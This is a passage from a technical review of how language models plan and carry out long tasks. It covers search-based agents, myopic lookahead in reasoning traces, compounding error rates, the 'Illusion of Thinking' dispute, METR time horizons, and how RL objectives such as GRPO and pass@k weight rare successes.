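2. The program simulates 16 paths, each up to three steps long. At each state it follows the action with the highest value of Q + 1.4 √(log N / (n + 1)), where Q is the average result of earlier paths through that action, N is the number of visits to the state and n is the number of times the program has tried the action there.
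3. The language model scores each path as a whole, by comparing it with other paths. If a path closely resembles one it has already scored, the program reuses the old score.
4. The program adds the score to the average for every action along the path, so a good result three steps away raises the value of the first action.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest average and then plans afresh from wherever it ends up.

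The square root in step 2 keeps the search from settling on one option too early. Suppose the program has tried A eight times, with an average of 0.6, and B once, with a result of 0.4. The formula gives 1.29 for A and 1.87 for B, so the next simulation goes through B.

FLARE raised average accuracy to 71.8% on CWQ, 89.9% on WebQSP and 87.8% on GrailQA, which is 11 to 12 points above the single-step strategy. It chose a trap first in 17.8% of cases and recovered from 29.7% of first errors. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the sixth. FLARE's remaining failures came mostly from looping or stopping too soon. The search uses a lot of compute, averaging about 21,000 tokens per question with the small Llama model. Without the limit on proposed actions, it needed about 61,000 for similar accuracy.

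The researchers also tried FLARE on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with 200 tasks. An ordinary agent succeeded on 61.3% of them and FLARE on 77.8%. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting and used no search program, reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task in 200. This result fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can't replace explicit planning at the time of acting.

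### How training changes the argument

The propositions assume that the scores stay fixed, but reinforcement learning changes them. Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. It then picks B in about 40% of its rollouts, and if it goes on to get the reward, training makes B more likely. Eventually B has the higher score, and the greedy choice is correct. In general, choosing the highest-scoring action is optimal if each score equals the total reward obtainable after that action. Wang and colleagues explicitly don't assume that scores have this property, but RLVR makes a model more likely to choose actions that lead to reward later.

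This works only if the model reaches the reward during training. If it picked B once in 10,000 rollouts, it would probably never learn that B leads to the reward. The learned preference also has to carry over to new situations, and a model facing an unfamiliar puzzle may not have learned any preference that applies. In such cases, the model still has good reason to work out the consequences before choosing.

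Models trained by RLVR can look ahead to some extent in their written reasoning. They can try A, notice the dead end, and try B, with no effect on the world until they answer. The greedy policy in the theorem can't do this. The models in the graph experiments, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, didn't work this way either, since they came out before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. So the theorem doesn't apply directly to current reasoning models, though they may not make good use of the lookahead they write down.

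### Written lookahead that barely affects the choice

The best test so far comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had language models play four-in-a-row, a game where two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 then converted each trace into a tree of the moves and replies that the model had considered.

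Models that considered more first moves won more often. With the number of first moves held constant, looking further ahead had no detectable effect on winning. The maximum depth averaged only 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. An earlier study estimated 4 to 6 for people, but it used a different method, so the comparison is rough.

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of a tree best predicted the move that the model went on to play. They gave each position a value h(s), based on how close the pieces were to the centre and on how many unblocked lines of two, three or four each player had. They combined the values like this:

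V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (best value among the positions that follow)

"Best" means best for the player about to move. At the end of a branch, V(s) is just h(s). If γ is 1, only the ends of the branches count, as in a full search. If γ is 0, the player judges each candidate move only by the position immediately after it. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every language model analysed.

They also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. When they also deleted everything about the chosen move, the models switched to another move 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of the time, so the written reasoning affects the choice. But restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences lowered these rates to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead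 as well reduced them by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that these models often write out lookahead that has little effect on what they do, but it has limits. A "shallow" paragraph might contain a verdict on a move that the model reached through deeper analysis, and deleting that analysis would then change nothing. The value h(s) also counts lines of three that are about to become four, so even the myopic player partly accounts for the next move. The evidence also comes from only one game, played by models that are no longer the strongest.

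Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lookahead may be sensible if a model's picture of the board becomes unreliable a few moves ahead. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from models trained by reinforcement learning on a three-by-three board game. In one, the model's written plan depends on the opponent playing on a square that is already occupied. In the other, the model counts two O pieces and one empty square on a board with one O and six empty squares. The model chooses an optimal move both times. These examples show that a model can choose a correct move without a correct plan, but two examples can't show how common this is.

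### Why pretraining may not teach lookahead

An older argument is that the problem comes from next-token prediction. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a very simple task that requires looking ahead. Several separate paths lead out from a central node, like the arms of a star, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives the centre, the goal and a shuffled list of the links, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

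The task is easy to solve backwards, because only one route leads from the goal to the centre. But during next-token training, the model sees the correct path so far and has to predict only the next node. After the first step, it can look up the path's latest node in the list of links and copy the node that follows it, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

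Only the first node after the centre requires a plan, and that node alone provides very little training signal. To predict it correctly, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal, and a procedure with one wrong step is usually no better than a guess. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, the model would have to find one combination out of 100,000 with no sign that it was getting closer.

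The experiments matched this account. After training on 200,000 examples, the models chose the first node at random, so their accuracy was about 20% with five arms and 50% with two. When the researchers started a model on a random arm, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Training on the reversed path greatly improved accuracy, and hiding the correct path during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) later also found that models learned the other nodes through the shortcut but chose the first no better than chance on new graphs.

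In the star graph task, the model never learns the right first step, which differs from the familiar worry that small errors multiply over a long answer. The result comes from small models that answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing could trace the path back from the goal before answering, which turns the task into the easy version. The result shows that next-token prediction can fail to teach lookahead even with plenty of examples, but it leaves open whether later training can teach it.

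### Knowing what to do and not doing it

In reinforcement learning, the model at least faces the consequences of its own first steps. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a row of buttons, each giving random rewards around its own average. The agent gets 50 presses. Trying a new button may mean a smaller reward now but can reveal a better button for later, so an agent that maximizes only the next reward explores too little.

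Google's Gemma 2 models soon settled on the best button they had found and hardly tried any new ones after about ten presses. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of them on average and the larger models 65%.

Schmied and colleagues also asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out a standard rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried buttons, calculate the values and then act on them. Its calculations identified the right button nearly nine times out of ten. Even then, it pressed the right button only about 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it chose the best of those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap". As with the unused lookahead in four-in-a-row, the model's reasoning contains the right information, but its action doesn't follow from it.

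Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap and reduced greediness, but didn't eliminate either. For the smallest model, the share of buttons tried rose by about 12 percentage points over 30,000 updates, after an initial fall. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised it further, from about 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, training raised the same model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, and the model learned to draw against a strong search program that had beaten it almost every time. These were small models with only 256 tokens for each decision, and doubling that limit improved the results. It therefore seems that training can reduce greediness, especially if the reward encourages exploration.

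### Preparing a word in advance

There is direct evidence that models sometimes prepare for later words, even without written reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written the second line, and altering this activity changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

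Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word caused it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. A simple case is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, but did so less often when the researchers switched off the activity that represented "accountant". Amplifying this activity in models that had got it wrong made the right answer much more likely.

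Planning over a whole line was much weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the internal representation of a rhyme, the larger models ended the second line with a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so the models were aiming for a rhyme without planning the words that led to it. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The studies may disagree partly because they set different standards for what counts as planning.

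Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reinforcement learning might help models plan. In pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake, so it may face more pressure to plan. This is a conjecture, and the planning they found inside the models covers a few words at most, far less than choosing a first push in Sokoban requires.

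## How errors build up over long plans

A model can choose every step of a plan correctly and still fail to carry it out. It might miscopy a list, add two numbers wrongly or lose track of which block it has just moved. These execution failures differ from planning failures, which come from poor early choices. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that researchers have often mistaken execution failures for planning failures, and so have concluded too quickly that models cannot reason.

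### The arithmetic of small error rates

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model must get the first step right, and the second, and so on to the end, so the probabilities multiply:

p = qⁿ

Here p is the success rate on the whole task, q is the success rate on each step, and n is the number of steps. With q = 0.99 and 100 steps, p is 37%, and it is the same with q = 0.999 and 1,000 steps, because the model makes one mistake on average in both cases. When the error rate per step is small, p depends almost entirely on the average number of mistakes, n(1−q), and is close to e^(−n(1−q)). With an average of one mistake, this gives e^(−1), or about 0.37.

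Solving the formula for n gives the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

n = ln s / ln q

| Correct per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. A further gain of only 0.09 percentage points, to 99.99%, makes it ten times longer again. Progress can therefore seem to stall on short tests while the length of task a model can handle keeps growing, which is the illusion that the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper refers to.

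### Recovering from mistakes, and making more of them

The formula treats every mistake as fatal. That is true of a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban, but a misplaced block can usually be picked up again. Suppose that a model on the right track slips with probability e at each step, and that after a slip it gets back on track with probability r at each step. Over a long task, its chance of being on track at any moment settles at

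r / (r + e)

If a model goes off track with probability e = 0.01 at each step and recovers with probability r = 0.2 at each step while off track, its chance of being on track at the end is about 95%, whether the task has 500 steps or 5,000. Without recovery, the chance of still being on track after 500 steps is under 1%. Noticing and repairing mistakes can therefore matter more than further reducing how often they occur.

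The formula also assumes a constant error rate. If early mistakes make later ones more likely and harder to repair, the model would do much worse. With e and r both at 0.05, it would be on track only half the time.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had to answer without written reasoning. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

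To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn because the models had a long text to keep track of. Larger models mostly avoided this loss. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and this happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a correct history.

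Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text the way it began, so a text full of wrong sums most plausibly continues with another wrong sum.

This effect begins only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why models complete so few steps before making one. It matters for tasks with repairable mistakes, where it raises e and may well lower r.

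Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success on the task, which weakens the tendency to continue the text in its existing style. Another is that these models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Gemma 3 12B, which had no such training, did better when the researchers removed older turns from its context, which gives some support to the second explanation. Telling models to recheck their earlier work was less useful, because the Gemma models ran out of context sooner and the Qwen3 models made new mistakes while checking.

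It is less clear how much self-conditioning affects agents on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores). They based these judgements on written descriptions, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it has the same weakness each time, not because the first mistake caused the second.

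In another test, the models received all the words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. No model that had to answer directly got past six words, including DeepSeek-V3. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, Gemini's result corresponds to one error in about 540 steps (99.81% accuracy per step) and GPT-5's to one in about 9,750 (99.99%). This is an easy kind of long task because numbers can be added in any order, but reasoning also greatly improved results when the models multiplied a chain of small matrices, where the order matters.

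### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about execution and planning began in 2025, when researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used these:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
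| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty cell | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Take two stacks apart and interleave them in one | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each did well on small puzzles but solved almost none past a certain size, which was around seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi and three pairs on River Crossing. Reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than the versions without reasoning, but they eventually failed too. They also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution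 procedure in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be approaching fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the reported failures reflected the experiments' design. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 32,767 moves, which at about ten tokens per move exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but the test still marked models wrong for not solving it.

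Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for precise figures.

The argument about length was originally based on the assumption that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up the space at six or seven disks, about where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that the models didn't do this. The corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the collapse, and Lawsen then argued that the models had chosen to stop early.

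Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also replied that the models had usually made an illegal or wrong move long before length could matter. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023.

To test whether unlucky sampling caused the failures, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next token. It still collapsed, and slightly earlier, solving no eight-disk puzzles compared with 18.2% under ordinary sampling. Finally, they pointed out that models had also failed on short puzzles, River Crossing with 11 moves and Checker Jumping with 24.

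Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. The objection about output length fails for the collapse that Apple reported, since 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens, and a model cutting its output short would stop writing instead of making a wrong move. The 15-disk program shows that the models could write out the procedure, which is in many textbooks, but a computer then carried it out. Together with Apple's finding that supplying the procedure didn't help, this shows that the Tower of Hanoi failures came from errors in carrying out the procedure.

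The compounding formula also predicts a sudden collapse here. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, and squaring this gives 3.3% for nine disks. With a true rate of 3.3%, 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time. The drop to zero therefore needs no special explanation, such as a reasoning limit at nine disks.

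The formula doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong within 50 moves with 12 disks but got through more than 100 with 10, so its error rate varied with the number of disks. The formula also doesn't explain why the amount of reasoning fell near the collapse.

Apple's test at temperature zero is informative, but it isn't evidence against compounding errors, because a model can still make mistakes when its sampling isn't random. If the model's most probable continuation is wrong in some position, the model will be wrong there every time, and a longer puzzle contains more positions where this can happen. The test also used only one model.

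The short puzzles are Apple's strongest evidence. To succeed only 10% of the time on an 11-move puzzle, a model would need to get about one move in five wrong, which is too high an error rate to call a small slip. In River Crossing, the models failed to find a plan that follows the rules. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice with them.

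Later models have written valid plans of hundreds of steps, and in one case 1,729, without tools, so the suggestion of a fundamental barrier has not held up. Those plans were for other puzzles, and every model still fails once a puzzle is large enough. But training and longer reasoning have raised the limit considerably since early 2025.

### Splitting a task into small steps

If errors come from carrying out many steps in one go, a program can reduce them by giving the model one step at a time and checking each result before continuing. Suppose the model errs on 1% of steps, and a checker catches 99% of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and has the model retry each step it rejects. About 1 in 10,000 accepted steps is then wrong, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to 90%.

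Many tasks have no such checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used agreement between repeated attempts instead. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. For each move it worked as follows:

1. The program gives a fresh copy of the model the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, and asks for one move and the position that results.
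2. It throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next copy.

The mathematics is that of a race between a right answer and a wrong one. If the model is right with probability q on each attempt, and the program waits for a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

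qᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ)

With k = 1, this is q. GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake about once in 1,000 steps, so without voting its chance of a perfect million-step solution would have been about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. With k = 2 the chance is 35%, and with k = 3 it is 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

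Voting works only if each vote covers a small number of steps. If the model gets 99% of steps right and each vote covers 1,000 steps, only about 1 vote in 23,000 will have every step right. The program would typically need tens of thousands of attempts to get even two correct answers that agree.

Voting also relies on the attempts making different mistakes. In a preliminary test on 10,000 positions, no position produced an error in both of two runs. Over the full million steps, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding long and malformed answers made these shared errors less common, apparently because the model tended to write at length and break the format once its reasoning about a position had gone wrong.

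Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so their result is only about execution, as they acknowledge. A few lines of ordinary code would solve the same puzzle. The result shows that a low error rate per step can be turned into near-perfect reliability, provided that someone can divide the task into steps and the model doesn't tend to repeat the same wrong answer at any of them.

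That last condition fails on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models handled most steps easily, but on a few "hard steps" they were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on these steps more likely. If each vote is right with probability q = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time when winning requires a three-vote lead and 2% when it requires a ten-vote lead.

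On the hard steps, which were not obviously difficult, the models usually picked the right move but then miscopied the board. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop one checker from a long row of the same colour, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Different models also made mistakes on largely different steps.

LEAD first samples several one-step answers from the model and accepts the shared answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. LEAD then takes a vote on the disputed step across these longer continuations. The model can get a step wrong when it comes first but right when it comes later in a sequence.

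The table gives success rates over 50 runs for GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting on single steps | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, the model always failed the 255-move puzzle but almost always solved the 288-move one. No formula based on length and an average error rate could produce that pattern. The outcome depends on whether the puzzle contains a step that this model consistently gets wrong.

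LEAD needs a lot of compute. Each 323-move solution took about 43.5 million tokens, or roughly 135,000 per move. LEAD also complicates the advice to make steps as small as possible, because a model that sees only one step cannot notice that its answer leads to an impossible board.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Steps are harder to count outside puzzles, so METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.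 Both horizons refer to human working time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. A user who wanted it to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore had to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. OpenAI's earlier o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes.

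This gap is wider than compounding alone would produce. If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, as in the table at the start of this section. For GPT-5, the ratio was 5.5, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model fails on some short tasks that are unusually hard for it, which lowers its 80% horizon, and succeeds on some long tasks that are unusually easy for it, which raises its 50% horizon.

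METR's breakdown of the results fits this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. Repeated attempts help only on the tasks with mixed results, so for tasks of this length, pass@k would level off at around two thirds as k grew, and pass^k at around one third.

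Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test and there were few very long tasks to distinguish it from a stronger model.

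Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2023 at 129 days. The 80% horizon has grown at a similar pace, so the gap between them has not closed. METR gave no 80% figure for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. In May 2026, when it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

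METR has since extended the test in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These capabilities are also described in its full title as increasingly hard to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models continued to improve on tasks that a program can check, but were weaker where success depends on judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

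Two re-analyses suggest caution about the exact horizon lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can shift its horizon by many minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so the ratio of 5.5 is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

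The larger uncertainty is how far these figures apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR has found that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation uses a separate index of model ability, which adds error, but only a very large error could account for a difference of that size.

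## How the training objective weighs rare successes

Pass@k is the better measure for a user who can check several attempts and keep one that works, while someone who asks once and acts on the answer is better served by pass@1. Whether reinforcement learning rewards a model's rare best outputs or its typical ones therefore affects which users the model serves well.

The claim that reinforcement learning rewards rare best outputs can mean three different things. It might mean that training maximises the best of k attempts, so that one success and 15 failures count for as much as 16 successes. Standard RLVR doesn't do this, though some newer methods do it on purpose. It might mean that each success gets a larger push when successes are rare. GRPO does this, but the older, simpler REINFORCE algorithm does not. Or it might mean that developers choose training tasks the model usually fails, which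 many of them do, within limits.

### Deriving the weight

The success rate p on a task is the total probability of all the correct rollouts. Its gradient, ∇p, is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise p fastest. Because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π,

∇p = Σ ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x)

where both sums run over the correct rollouts. This is also the average update when every correct rollout has an advantage of 1 and every wrong one has 0, which is REINFORCE in its plainest form. REINFORCE therefore raises p itself, and the average of p over tasks is pass@1.

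Now suppose that correct rollouts have some other advantage A₊ and wrong ones have A₋. The correct rollouts contribute A₊∇p to the average update. The wrong ones have a total probability of 1 − p, so they contribute A₋∇(1 − p), which is −A₋∇p. Together this makes

average update = (A₊ − A₋) ∇p

Only the gap between the two advantages affects what the model is trained to do. Subtracting the group's mean reward from every reward makes the updates less noisy and leaves the gap unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the gap, and therefore the training objective.

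This gap is the weight w(p) that an algorithm gives to a task with success rate p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) and Davis and Recht both show that many algorithms fit this form. If training maximises the average over tasks of an increasing function h(p), then by the chain rule w(p) is the derivative of h. Each way of setting the advantages therefore has its own objective, even if its designers did not intend one. With a large group of rollouts, GRPO has A₊ = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and A₋ = −p/√(p(1 − p)), so its weight is A₊ − A₋ = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

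| Method or objective | h(p) | w(p) | Weight at p = 1/16 | Weight at p = 1/2 | Weight at p = 15/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.13 | 2 | 4.13 |
| Log-likelihood | log p | 1/p | 16 | 2 | 1.07 |
| Pass@16 | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ | 16(1 − p)¹⁵ | 6.08 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because changing the step size multiplies the whole row. REINFORCE weights all tasks equally. GRPO gives extra weight to tasks with very low or very high success rates, so a task the model solves 15 times out of 16 counts as much as one it solves once in 16. Under GRPO, raising a success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, increases h about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The log-likelihood weight is larger for harder tasks but never drops below 1.

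Pass@16 training is far more extreme, weighting the task with one success in 16 attempts about 12,400 times as heavily as the task with a success rate of one half. On that second task, 16 attempts already contain a success 99.998% of the time, so pass@16 can hardly improve, and the model gets almost no training signal to succeed more than half the time.

### One success in 16

When one of 16 rollouts succeeds, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +3.87 and each of the 15 failures −0.26. When eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. The weights in the table are the gaps between these advantages, 4.13 and 2. GRPO therefore reinforces the lone success almost four times as strongly as each of the eight.

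GRPO doesn't necessarily learn more from the harder task. The eight successes on the easier task have an advantage of 1 each, which adds up to more than the 3.87 for the single success on the harder task. *ThinkPrior* (2026), which proposes a way to choose training tasks, notes that the squared advantages add up to the same total in both groups.

To compare the whole effect on each task, it helps to measure progress on the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is closer to the scale on which a network's raw scores work. Since ∇p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, the average push on the log-odds is w(p) × p(1 − p):

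| Method or objective | Push at p = 1/16 | Push at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Pass@16 | 0.36 | 0.0001 |

By this measure, GRPO still puts twice as much total weight on the task the model solves half the time as on the rarely solved one, because it only partly compensates for how seldom the rare success occurs. Of the four objectives, only log-likelihood and pass@16 put more total weight on the rarely solved task.

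The formula for GRPO's weight also overstates the weight in smaller groups, because it assumes a very large one. When p is 1/16, 36% of groups of 16 contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for groups of any size. For 16 rollouts, it gives a weight of 3.15 instead of 4.13 when p is 1/16, and 1.93 instead of 2 when p is 1/2. The weight in a group of 16 cannot exceed 3.87, the advantage of a lone success, but the large-group formula gives 100 for a task with one success in 10,000 attempts.

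Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. Their weight is 1, as *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) notes for the variant Dr. GRPO. Whether a model's training favoured rare successes can therefore depend on whether its version of GRPO includes this division.

### Training for the best of k attempts

Pass@k training scores k rollouts as a group, which succeeds if any of them is correct. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a rollout's advantage is the group's score with that rollout minus the group's score without it. A rollout therefore gets a nonzero advantage only if it is the group's only correct one, since otherwise the group's score would be the same without it. If each rollout is correct with probability p and k is 16, a group has exactly one success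 38% of the time when p is 1/16, but only 0.02% of the time when p is 1/2. Tang and colleagues point out that the signal is most frequent when p is about 1/k.

A cruder method gives every rollout in a group of k the group's score. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, the 15 wrong ones get the same reward as it does. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this "hitchhiking" in *RSPO*. The undeserved rewards cancel out over enough groups, but they add a lot of noise, which grows with k.

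RSPO avoids this by rewarding only the correct rollouts. If c of n rollouts are correct, each correct one gets the weight

k × C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

The fraction is the probability that k − 1 of the other rollouts, chosen at random, are all wrong. With 16 rollouts and k = 4, a lone success gets a weight of 4, and each of eight successes gets 0.49. With k = 8, a lone success gets 8, each of eight successes gets 0.01, and the weight is zero when there are ten or more successes. The choice of k therefore determines how quickly the weight on each success falls as the model improves at a task.

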